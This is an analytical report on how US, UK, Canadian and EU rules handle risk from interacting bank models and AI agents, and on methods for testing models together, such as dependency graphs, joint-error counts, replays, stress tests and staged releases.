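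There are good reasons for a lighter approach. To review 2,500 models every year, a bank would have to finish about ten reviews every working day. Many of those models do little harm when they are wrong, and reviewing them takes time away from the important ones. A bank could use the time it saves to test combinations of models, but it has no particular reason to do so.

In a footnote, the agencies also limit their promise of no supervisory criticism by keeping the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They could still act against a bank that suffered large losses because it ignored known dependencies. But this power works best after something has gone wrong, whereas an examiner under SR 11-7 could ask to see a bank's work on aggregate risk before any loss.

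### AI agents and the OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they considered these systems novel and rapidly evolving. Banks are supposed to govern them through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (April 2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

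An American Banker opinion piece accepts that SR 11-7 suited statistical models better than language models, but warns that removing a framework without replacing it is dangerous. Banks may not have filled the gap themselves. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that fewer than 30% of European banks surveyed had brought generative and agentic AI into their model-risk frameworks. Because the survey covers Europe, it shows that the gap can exist but doesn't measure its size at US banks.

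On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. A recent executive order uses the name "Super Intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence, so the framework is about the AI systems banks already use. It is mainly relevant to generative AI and agents, since SR 26-2 covers the rest.

The framework has sixteen components, ranging from a system's permitted uses to cybersecurity and audit. The OCC suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. This approach suits system-level failures better than SR 26-2's definition does, because a simple rule can do a lot of damage when other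 systems act on its output.

Some of the components deal with connections between systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank classifying a use of AI may consider interdependencies, along with factors such as how reversible a decision is and how many customers it affects. Reports to managers may cover concentrations, such as many systems depending on one supplier. Plans for handling failures may cover outside agents that contact the bank, such as one a customer sends to negotiate a debt.

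But the OCC adds that the framework does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Banks don't have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, and examiners shouldn't treat AI as its own category of risk. This is partly sensible, because if a customer-service agent gives away private data, the bank has a privacy problem whether or not AI caused it, and counting the loss again under "AI" would give managers no new information. The drawback is that a fault in one language model could cause small privacy, credit and fraud problems on the same day. Three departments would each record a minor incident, and nobody would be responsible for adding them up.

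The framework places no duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably read it anyway to find out what examiners may ask.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, guidance for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. One stated purpose of the model inventory is to help a bank identify interdependencies between its models. This is firmer than SR 11-7, which only called such information useful, and SR 26-2 is weaker still. But banks following SS1/23 still validate each model individually, so a bank could map every interdependency between its models without ever counting how often two of them are wrong together.

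Canada's bank supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, so a Canadian bank can't leave a language model out of its model-risk framework merely because the technology is new. Each model gets a risk rating that determines how closely the bank must examine it. As with materiality in the United States, a rating for each model may not reflect what happens when several run together.

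The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law rather than guidance for supervisors, and it regulates AI systems one at a time. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers must show that they meet the legal requirements before selling them or putting them into use, and again after any substantial modification. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from that category. The lender's credit-scoring model would therefore need an assessment, but the fraud model that determines which applicants it scores and which accounts it is later trained on would not.

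The Act has some provisions on interactions. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe how the system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable, and monitoring after release must analyse these interactions where relevant. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. These duties are more specific than anything in SR 26-2, but they fall mainly on each system's provider. A company that sells a credit-scoring model to 30 banks can't easily know which fraud models each bank runs beside it.

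### How banks measure aggregate risk

US supervisors pressed some banks to act on what SR 11-7 says about aggregate risk. *Banks warned off machine learning for model risk* reports that certain firms under Federal Reserve supervision had to analyse the interactions and dependencies between their models. Some of them tried machine learning for this, which worried regulators, and banks accepted that they "cannot hide behind a complex tool". A model that measures the risk of other models also needs validation, and one that nobody can explain would add to the risk.

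Shi, Young and Cao (2015) noted in *On aggregate model risk management* that the industry still had no standard way to measure model risk. They proposed a framework and advised banks to measure what models have in common and how they depend on each other.

Many banks use scorecards. In the version the consultancy Guidehouse describes, each model's owner fills in a form about such things as the model's complexity, its impact and the checks it has passed. The bank then weights the answers, partly by how connected the model is to others, to produce a risk score. Scorecards are cheap and work for any type of model, so a bank can use them to decide which of its 2,500 models to examine first. Software makes scoring easier. In the Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), 65% of respondents used a model-risk application for some of the work, and inventories and scorecards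 were among the top uses.

A scorecard does not measure how often models fail together. Suppose each fraudulent application that gets past both of the lender's models costs $5,000. The loss is $125,000 if the two models' errors are independent, and $2.5 million if they always miss the same applications. Each model would get the same score in both cases, because its complexity, impact and individual error rate would be the same. The models' owners also supply the scorecard answers, and they may not know that another team has started using their output.

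Brotcke and Brastow, who both worked at regional Federal Reserve Banks, tried to replace some of this judgement with statistics in *Assessment of model risk in the aggregate* (2018). They proposed two indices for use within families of similar models, such as a bank's models of card default. The Model Robustness Index draws on how well each model fits its data and how robust it is. The Model Stability Index uses monitoring data to track how each model's performance changes over time.

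These indices let managers compare models on one scale and see when a whole family is getting worse. If ten default models all lose stability in the same month, something has probably affected all ten, which might not be obvious from ten separate monitoring reports. But the indices summarise evidence about each model's own performance, so they don't show whether two stable, robust models miss the same frauds. Grouping similar models also leaves out links between families, such as the link between a fraud model and a credit-limit model.

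Network analysis examines the connections between models more directly. *Model risk managers grapple with interconnectedness* reports that State Street did this work after feedback from regulators. Litvinova and Dighe drew each stress-test model as a point and each flow of data as an arrow, and gave each model the risk score from its own validation. They then looked at every route, direct or indirect, by which a model could affect others. The approach resembles Google's early algorithm, which ranked web pages by the pages that linked to them.

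In a simple version of such a score, a model's influence halves with each step:

influence = risk score × (½ × direct links + ¼ × two-step routes + ⅛ × three-step routes + …).

Suppose a model that generates economic scenarios has a low risk score of 1, but feeds four models directly and reaches others by six two-step routes. If each direct link counts as 0.5 and each two-step route as 0.25, its influence is 1 × (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25) = 3.5. A credit-limit model with a higher risk score of 3 but only one direct link has an influence of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A bank that ranked the two models by risk score alone would wrongly examine the credit-limit model first.

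The result is a ranking, not an estimate of loss. Halving the influence at each step assumes that errors shrink as they travel, but a downstream model can magnify them. If two models form a loop, the formula still gives a finite score, even when errors in the real loop would grow without limit. Litvinova and Dighe note that a bank could add data on how strongly each model responds to its inputs. That would address the problem with halving, but the bank would have to measure every response.

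State Street's stress-test models were also an unusually easy case, because they had few links to models used for anything else. A lender's everyday models are connected through customers as well as data. If the credit-limit model makes it harder for people to pay an unexpected bill, it changes the defaults from which the credit-scoring model learns. The map would have no arrow between the two models, because no data flow from one to the other.

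Some banks draw diagrams of the dependencies between their models without calculating a score. *Visualisation of model risk propagation* argues that a diagram conveys these dependencies faster and more completely than written documentation, and can show where tools that use a model's output reduce or amplify its errors. *This tangled web* suggests that banks' worries about their links to other firms may have kept them from noticing the links between their own models.

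A bank can estimate its combined model losses in dollars by simulating them together, but it has to specify how strongly the losses are correlated. For ten models whose yearly losses from errors each have a standard deviation of $10 million, the standard deviation of the total is about $32 million if the losses are independent, $61 million if every pair has a correlation of 0.3, and $100 million if they are all perfectly correlated. The result depends mostly on the correlation, which validation reports on ten separate models don't contain.

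### Is validating one model at a time enough?

Supporters of the existing approach can point out that SR 11-7 defines aggregate risk broadly and never limited banks to assessing models one at a time. The work at State Street shows that the guidance had some effect. On this view, banks that missed system-level failures were applying the guidance poorly, and they need better supervision rather than a new kind of rule. It is hard to know how often the guidance worked, because banks have little reason to publish the failures they avoided.

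A bank can also define a model more broadly. Under SR 11-7, a model is a "method, system, or approach", and its components may include other models. The lender could treat its fraud and credit-limit models as one model that uses applications and payments to set a credit limit. Validators would then back-test the final limits, and any error that passed from one part to the other would show up in the results. This would also catch the error in expected loss, where multiplying the averages for default and recovery gives the wrong result even though each average is correct.

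Testing the whole chain works well when the chain is short and changes slowly. If five models feed one decision and each changes four times a year, the bank has to retest the chain 20 times a year. It still has to test each model separately, because a poor result for the chain doesn't show which model caused it, and errors in two models can cancel and produce a good result. The bank also has to decide where the chain ends. If the credit limit affects missed payments, and missed payments affect the next version of the credit score, a test of the complete chain would have to include customers' behavior.

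Testing models separately can't measure how often they fail together, or show whether two models that are stable alone stay stable when both retrain. Only a test that runs the models together can do either, and neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 describes one.

The timing of reviews creates another gap. Under SR 11-7, a material change to a model called for a new validation of that model. If the fraud team changes its score, the fraud model needs validation, but the credit-limit model that uses the score appears not to, because it hasn't changed. The annual review was the fallback, but if ten models feed the credit-limit model and each changes twice a year, its inputs change 20 times between reviews. Monitoring should pick up the larger effects sooner. SR 26-2 keeps monitoring but no longer sets a deadline for reviewing the model again.

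When a bank validates a model, it also can't account for what it doesn't know about other firms. The quantitative funds of August 2007 couldn't see how many others held the same shares. A lender doesn't know whether every competitor will also refuse an applicant it has just refused, or which of those competitors use the same vendor's score. Even a complete inventory at one firm wouldn't contain this information. A supervisor that examines many banks could collect it, but guidance on how each bank should manage its own models doesn't provide for that.

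Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that banks would prevent too few shared failures even if they understood them perfectly. Suppose moving its agents to a less common foundation model would cost a bank $5 million a year. The move would save the bank $3 million in expected losses and save other banks $4 million, because a fault at one bank would be less likely to spread. The banking system as a whole would gain from the move, but a bank that counts only its own savings won't make it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators need to limit shared dependence on any one model in advance, since monitoring can't remove the common risk.

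The paper's strongest mathematical results concern harm that can't be undone, and assume that no reviewer can stop the harmful action in time. These assumptions fit an agent that sends thousands of payments in a few seconds better than a system where a person has to approve each large payment, or where a bank can reverse a mistaken credit limit the next morning. Its figures are illustrative, so they don't show how much dependence is too much.

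Model-risk guidance is one of several defences against failures that spread between firms. Stock exchanges can also halt trading, and supervisors can run stress tests across many banks, so it would be unfair to blame SR 11-7 for losses like those of August 2007. The criticism is stronger for failures within one bank, because SR 11-7 allowed banks, and somewhat encouraged them, to look for system-level failures, but the only tests it spelled out can't find shared errors or unstable loops. SR 26-2 still allows banks to look for these failures but drops much of the encouragement.

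### Four failures under the rules

Suppose the fraud team corrects a score that used to report half the true probability, but the credit-limit model still doubles it. A bank that followed SR 11-7 closely would have caught this, because the sentence on downstream models called for a test that would have shown the credit-limit model's estimates jumping from 4% to 8% on the new scores. The bank would still have missed the marketing team's use of the same score, which wasn't in the inventory and so couldn't be tested. Under SR 26-2, a bank might run the same test when it examines dependencies. If it didn't, monitoring would probably reveal the fault within weeks as credit limits fell for no apparent reason, but by then customers would have the wrong limits.

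The Equifax error of 2022 would have been harder to catch. SR 11-7 told banks to verify that outside data remained accurate and mentioned credit-bureau data as a possible benchmark, so a lender might have compared Equifax's scores with another bureau's. Suppose the error lowered 12% of scores by an average of five points, and so lowered the overall average by 0.6 points. If a person's scores from the two bureaus typically differ by 30 points in either direction, chance alone moves the average difference across 10,000 applicants by about 0.3 points. A lender with that many applicants might just have noticed the 0.6-point drop. With 1,000 applicants, chance would move the average difference by nearly a full point and hide the error.

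A test at Equifax itself would have been far easier, but SR 11-7 was guidance for banks, not for credit bureaus. It did tell banks to expect vendors to monitor their products and disclose the results. Once lenders heard about the error, a bank with a good model inventory could have looked up every model that used Equifax data and every decision that needed correcting. SR 26-2 still recommends monitoring vendors' models, and an inventory that meets its description would serve the same purpose.

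Neither version would have worked well for the credit-scoring and credit-limit models that retrain on accounts they have both influenced. With monthly retraining, the credit-scoring model's error would have grown from 1 to 1.57 by month 12. An annual review under SR 11-7 would have found that the forecasts were poor, and the credit team would have corrected them. But the credit-limit model would still have had an error of 1.57, and half of that would have passed to the credit-scoring model at the next retraining, bringing its error back up to 0.78 within a month. The review would have detected the error but not the feedback loop between the models, and an inventory of inputs wouldn't have revealed the loop either, because neither model uses the other's output.

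The rules also offer little protection against the collections agent's misreading of the fraud agent's "account cleared" note. SR 11-7 covered only models with quantitative outputs, which a written note is not, although the supervisors wanted banks to keep rigorous controls on other methods too. SR 26-2 explicitly excludes both agents. An OCC examiner could ask about interdependencies under the new framework and might discover that the two agents share a file. But a bank that classified each agent by its possible consequences could reasonably rate both as low-risk, since one writes internal notes and the other cancels reminder calls that staff can easily reinstate. The bank would then apply its lightest controls to both, and would have no instruction to test whether the collections agent interprets the fraud agent's notes correctly.

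## How to test and monitor models as one system

The lender's five models make only ten pairs, but a bank with 500 models has 124,750. If testing one pair took one person a day, testing them all would take about 570 people a full year. The bank therefore first has to find out which models can affect each other.

### Drawing the dependency graph

A dependency graph shows which models, data sources and services feed each model and decision. To draw one, staff record where each model's inputs come from, who uses its output and what happens to customers as a result. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes how a team might do part of this for a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. The team logs which database tables each input comes from, sets up alerts for changes to those tables, and displays the model's age so that staff notice if retraining has failed.

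A graph that shows only the scores passing between models leaves out most of the lender's connections.

| What the graph includes | Linked pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Scores that one model passes to another | 3 |
| Also shared data suppliers | 4 |
| Also shared customers and their accounts | At least 8 |

The fraud and credit-scoring models both feed the credit-limit model and use the same credit bureau. The marketing team also uses the fraud scores. The other links run through customers. For example, the fraud model holds back a payment, and the collections model then queues the customer for a call. With so few models, the graph rules out hardly any pairs, but it shows what kind of test each pair needs.

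Testing only the linked pairs saves far more work at a large bank. *On model risk and interconnectedness in banks* (Kihlström, 2018) maps a simplified bank with 19 models and inputs. About 32 of the 171 possible pairs were directly linked, an average of 1.7 links for each model or input. At the same ratio, a bank with 500 models would have about 840 linked pairs out of 124,750 possible ones, though a real network may be denser.

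Testing in pairs is inefficient when many models share a data source. If 60 models use one credit bureau, they make 1,770 pairs, but the bank can test them all together by corrupting the bureau's data once and running all 60 on it. The table gives a rough budget, in which every figure except the number of pairs is invented.

| Tests for a bank with 500 models | Number | Staff days each | Total days |
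|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 124,750 | 1 | 124,750 |
| Directly linked pairs | 840 | 1 | 840 |
| Shared data sources and services | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Groups of models that act on the same customers | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The last three rows add up to 1,440 days, or between six and seven people for a year.

The direction of the arrows matters when a bank decides what to test first. Kihlström scored each model mainly by what flows into it. The value-at-risk model ranked first, with 5.7, and the model that generates economic scenarios ranked fourth, with 2.8. Kihlström concluded that such scores are better for finding models that other models' errors would harm than for finding where the errors start. Following the arrows in the other direction gives the scenario model 5.4 and the value-at-risk model 1.3. A bank could use the first ranking to decide where to put monitors and the second to decide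 which changes to test most thoroughly.

No firm can draw the whole dependency graph from its own records. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used public documents to trace the models and datasets behind four language-model releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some that the developers had not known about. Qwen3 32B had helped generate training data for Olmo 3 and had also graded Olmo 3's answers during training. The true number of dependencies is probably higher, because developers don't report everything.

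Many firms have not mapped even their own systems. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks, for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. The teams in five of the discussions had no systematic overview of their system. One team spent two weeks tracing a fault to a changed setting several stages upstream. Another team, which had a graph of its data processing, could see at once which filter was removing its data.

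### When component tests are enough

Testers can check some linked models separately by using assume-guarantee reasoning. They assume that each model's inputs stay within stated limits, and confirm that its outputs then stay within limits of their own. If the first model's output limits fall within the second model's input limits, the two work together and don't need a joint test.

| Model | Assumption | Guarantee |
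|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring | The bureau's data are complete and current | The default probability is within 1 point of the true value |
| Credit-limit | The default probability is within 1 point of the true value | The credit limit is within $700 of the right one |

The $700 is made up of $400 for a one-point error in the probability and $300 for the credit-limit model's own error. No statistical model meets such a guarantee for every customer. But if each guarantee holds for 95% of customers, both hold for at least 90%, however the exceptions overlap. The credit-scoring team can then release a new version without a joint test, as long as that version still meets its guarantee.

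An unstated assumption can make this reasoning wrong. Suppose the old credit-scoring model gave the probability of default within 12 months and the new one gives it within 24. For a customer with a 4% risk each year, the new model correctly gives about 7.8%. The credit-limit model treats this as the 12-month probability, which overstates the risk by 3.8 points, and sets the limit about $1,500 too low. Both models still pass their own tests because neither team wrote down the period.

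Ron and colleagues found a real example when AI agents wrote the missile-interceptor program. The specification left open which of two angles to compare with a threshold. Both choices give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification also required comparisons at limited precision, so the two choices sometimes gave different answers near the threshold.

In a feedback loop, each model's guarantee depends on the other's. The lender's two retraining models can both stay within an error limit of 1 if 0.3 of each model's error passes to the other, but not if 0.5 does.

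Component tests are also enough if the lender could bear the loss from the worst possible overlap. For two models that each miss 5% of frauds, the worst case is that both miss the same 5%.

### Looking for unsafe interactions with STPA

Testing rarely exposes an unstated assumption, because nobody thinks to test it. Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can reveal such assumptions before any test. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works.

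Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the control loops, showing what takes each action, what it affects and what feedback comes back. Finally, they consider four ways each action could be unsafe and look for possible causes.

Suppose the lender wants to keep customers who have paid on time from losing credit. In one loop, the credit-limit model sets a limit, the customer spends and repays, and the payment record goes back to the model. The lender would examine the model's cuts to the limit.

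| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | A customer loses a job and keeps an $8,000 limit |
| It happens when it shouldn't | A customer who paid on time gets a lower limit |
| It happens at the wrong time | The cut comes before staff have checked a held payment |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The limit stays low after staff release the payment |

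The analysts then ask how a customer who paid on time could get a lower limit. They find that the payment record has only two values, "paid" and "late", so a payment held by the fraud model counts as late. The lender can add a third value, "held", and change the credit-limit model so that it doesn't treat held payments as late. It can then use a few test cases to check that the rule works.

A small team might analyse this loop in a few days. The method gives no failure rates, and it depends on having people who know how both models work. Leveson studied spacecraft losses after the accidents and did not test whether STPA would have prevented them.

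### Counting joint errors on shared cases

To count joint errors, the lender needs cases with known outcomes that both models can score. It runs both models on every case, including those that one model would normally have removed before the other saw them, and counts how often both are wrong. For a joint failure rate p and a margin of error m, the number of cases it needs for 95% confidence is about

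n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Estimating a rate of 1.7% to within 0.3 points takes about 7,100 fraudulent applications. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, the lender needs about 710,000 applications to collect that many.

It takes far fewer cases to find out whether the errors overlap more than chance would explain. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give a suitable test. If two models make F₁ and F₂ errors on T cases and share O of them, then

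z = (O − F₁F₂/T) / √[F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))].

The z-score is near zero if the errors are independent, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose the lender tests 1,000 frauds, and each model misses 50, including 17 that both miss. If the errors were independent, we would expect 2.5 shared misses, so the z-score is about 9.6.

Nogueira and colleagues applied the test to programs that language models wrote for 224 problems. Every program had already passed three basic tests. On average, 66% of the pairs still failed together significantly more often than they would by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did so on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. The study is good evidence that running programs on the same cases reveals overlapping failures that separate acceptance tests miss, though none of the programs were bank models.

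The lender's table of confirmed frauds understates the joint failure rate, because frauds that both models miss are the least likely to be recorded as frauds. Many will look like ordinary defaults. Checking approved accounts at random would be slow. With a million applications and about 900,000 approvals, the 169 frauds that both models miss would be about one approval in 5,000. The lender would do better to investigate accounts on which the customer never made a payment.

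### Replaying the whole chain before a change

Before the fraud team releases a new version, the lender can run past applications through the whole chain twice, once with the old fraud model and once with the new one, and compare the final decisions. This test requires the original inputs, the outcomes and a working copy of every model. If a replay of 3,000 cases produces no harmful changes, the lender can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such changes is below 0.1%.

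Wu and colleagues used replays to find failures in object detection, and Nushi and colleagues used them to find failures in captioning. Tests of the separate components would have missed these failures.

After the first replay, the main cost is storing the data and old model versions. If a bank's 500 models each change twice a year, it has to run about four replays every working day, so software has to start them automatically. The dependency graph lets the software skip everything that isn't downstream of the change.

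A replay should include some cases with missing or delayed inputs, because stored inputs can be cleaner than live ones. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave and passes its predictions to another model that ranks promotions. If the first model's inputs arrive too late, its predictions shift and so do the promotions. A replay can't show how customers would have reacted to a different decision. Nushi and colleagues' method also works only for systems without loops.

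### Shocking every model at once

A joint stress test applies one extreme event to every model and adds up the effects. Suppose the credit bureau goes offline for a day. The fraud model holds more payments, the credit-scoring model refers more applicants to staff, and the credit-limit model freezes increases. Each change leads to 600 extra phone calls, and the call centre can take 1,000. Each model would pass its own stress test, but together they produce 1,800 calls.

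Testers can draw up a list of events to try from the dependency graph, because any shared source in it could fail. The lender might test its few sources in a week or two, while the large bank in the budget above would need 200 staff days.

A stress test covers only the events someone has thought of. Staff can partly overcome this limit by starting from a bad outcome, such as an overloaded call centre, and working out how large an event would cause it. The Waymo outage supports such tests only in hindsight, because Waymo did not find the failure in advance.

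### Simulating customers and rivals

A closed-loop simulation includes customers' reactions, which a replay leaves out. Simulated customers respond to the models' decisions, the models retrain on the results, and the cycle repeats. The tester introduces an error into one model and checks whether the error grows. With the lender's two retraining models, it grows if each model takes on more than 40% of the other's error.

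Real people may not behave like simulated ones. The lender can partly check this with a small experiment, changing limits slightly at random for some customers and measuring how many more payments they miss. Suppose the lender estimates that each model takes on 0.3 of the other's error, give or take 0.15. The true value could be as high as 0.45, which is above 0.4, so the lender can't conclude that the loop is stable. With four times as many customers, the margin would fall to about 0.075. If the estimate were still 0.3, the upper end of the range would be about 0.375, which is below 0.4.

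Rivals are harder to simulate, because a firm can't experiment on them freely and they may change their methods. It can still test its pricing model against several kinds of rival, such as those that never change their price, always match the firm's or undercut it. The rule that kept bordeebook's price 27% above its competitor's would have failed such a test within a few simulated weeks.

The simulations of pricing programs and recommenders exposed failures that testing one model against fixed data would miss, but they don't show how often those failures happen in live markets. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend combining simulations with data from real use.

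### Holding some customers back from every change

A global holdout is a random group of customers whom the firm keeps on the old versions of all its models. After a year, the firm compares them with everyone else. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes, which separate trials of each model do not.

Suppose the lender has 200,000 customers, 4% of whom default each year, and it keeps 5% of all customers on the old models. It can then detect a difference in the default rate of about 0.4 percentage points. If the new models earn an extra $10 per customer each year, this holdout costs $100,000 a year in lost earnings, plus the cost of running the old models. A bank with ten million customers could hold back only 1% and detect a difference of about 0.12 percentage points, but it would lose $1 million a year in earnings.

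The comparison doesn't show which models caused a difference. It also misses harm that affects both groups equally, such as long waits at a shared call centre. The lender can't safely keep customers on last year's fraud model, so it would have to update that model for everyone, and the comparison then couldn't reveal failures that involve the fraud model.

Some teams use holdouts, at least for single models. In two of Leest and colleagues' seven discussions, teams said they made predictions for a small group without acting on them. In two others, regulations or business risk prevented this. The study did not measure how many faults the holdouts revealed, or whether any came from interactions between models.

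### Releasing in stages, with automatic stops

Even a change that passes every test should reach customers gradually. The lender might apply it to 1% of customers, then 5%, then 25%, and stop automatically if complaints, held payments or refusals exceed limits it set in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing for AI agents too, where each stage slightly increases the possible harm.

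The limits should cover the whole system, because each team's own measures may look fine even when the system is failing. But too many alarms make monitoring useless, and practitioners told Leest and colleagues that monitoring every stage produced many false alarms. One team responded only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in an input's missing values and a shift in the model's predictions.

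The early stages of a rollout can't reveal failures that occur only at scale. In the earlier calculation for driverless taxis, staff could answer 60 requests a minute, and a citywide outage produced 90. With half the fleet on the road, the same outage would produce 45 requests and no backlog. A backlog would form only once more than two-thirds of the fleet was running. Stops also can't catch defaults within weeks, because defaults take longer than that to appear.

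Before the release, the lender should also rehearse restoring the old models after a stop. If the credit-limit team has retrained its model on the new fraud scores, restoring only the old fraud model recreates the mismatch that the retraining fixed, so the lender has to restore both models together.

### What a different model or vendor buys

If a joint-error table shows too much overlap, the lender can replace one of the models with a different kind. Suppose a new fraud model shares only half of the credit-scoring model's hard cases, which reduces the frauds that both models miss from 169 to 89 in 10,000. At $5,000 per fraud, this saves $400,000 a year. The new model costs $300,000 a year more to license and maintain, and turns away 500 more good customers worth $100 each, so the lender gains $50,000. If the two models shared three-quarters of their hard cases, they would both miss 129 frauds,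 and the lender would lose $150,000 by switching.

Experiments with language models have found similarly modest benefits. Nogueira and colleagues had groups of three programs vote on each answer. When the programs came from more than one language model, voting gave 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, compared with 27% when they all came from a single model. Changing the instructions or the programming language made much less difference. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, but one of its members reached 98% alone.

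In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A firm that knows which model is best is often better off using it alone, but voting is more useful when the firm can't tell. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 68% of the groups of three programs made no errors in a million cases, compared with 56% of the single programs.

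Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together. Texts with a similar structure compress better together, and the method corrects for length and for how often each character appears. The study covered 38 models. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs that differed more were less likely to share wrong answers, but the association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. Highly diverse groups of five models gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The measure needs no answer key, so a firm could use it to decide which pairs to test first, but it is too weak to replace the tests.

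Using models from different companies offers even less protection. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share errors even across suppliers. Spiro notes that the errors of models from three companies had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though the human figures may come from different kinds of question. One possible cause is that suppliers trained their models on output from the same third model.

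### What supervisors could do with data from many firms

If ten banks each refuse 20% of reliable borrowers, the share refused by all ten could be anything from zero to 20%, and no bank could narrow that range using only its own records.

A supervisor could check whether banks refuse the same reliable borrowers by sending every bank the same 1,000 applications from such borrowers, with the names removed, and collecting the decisions. If ten banks refused the same 4% of applicants, the margin of error would be about 1.2 points. The banks would not have to reveal their models. Bommasani and colleagues' experiment with hiring models shows that a similar test is feasible, although one company had supplied all the models and the researchers had access to its data.

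The test would be less accurate for banks that also use their own records of a customer's payments, because the common file would not contain them. A bank might also adjust its models to the file, so the supervisor would need new applications each time.

Supervisors could also combine the banks' dependency graphs. Each bank might list a different fraud tool, but the combined graph could show that most of the tools use the same language model. For trading firms, supervisors could similarly record which firms hold which assets. If 30 funds each hold half a day's trading volume in a share, any one of them can sell within a week without much effect on the price, but together they hold 15 days' volume.

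With such data, a supervisor could run a stress test in rounds. Suppose each of ten banks reports that it would sell $2 billion of bonds after a shock and assumes that its sale would lower prices by 0.3%. The supervisor adds up the sales, estimates that selling $20 billion would lower prices by 3%, and asks the banks how they would respond. This partly answers the objection that no firm can test a market, because no bank has to guess what the others will do.

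The results would still depend on how honestly and accurately banks predict their own behaviour in a crisis, and would leave out firms that the supervisor has no power to question. A yearly exercise would also become outdated if banks changed their models every month. Supervisors could ask banks to report, as they happen, the changes most likely to affect other firms, such as a move to a new language-model supplier.
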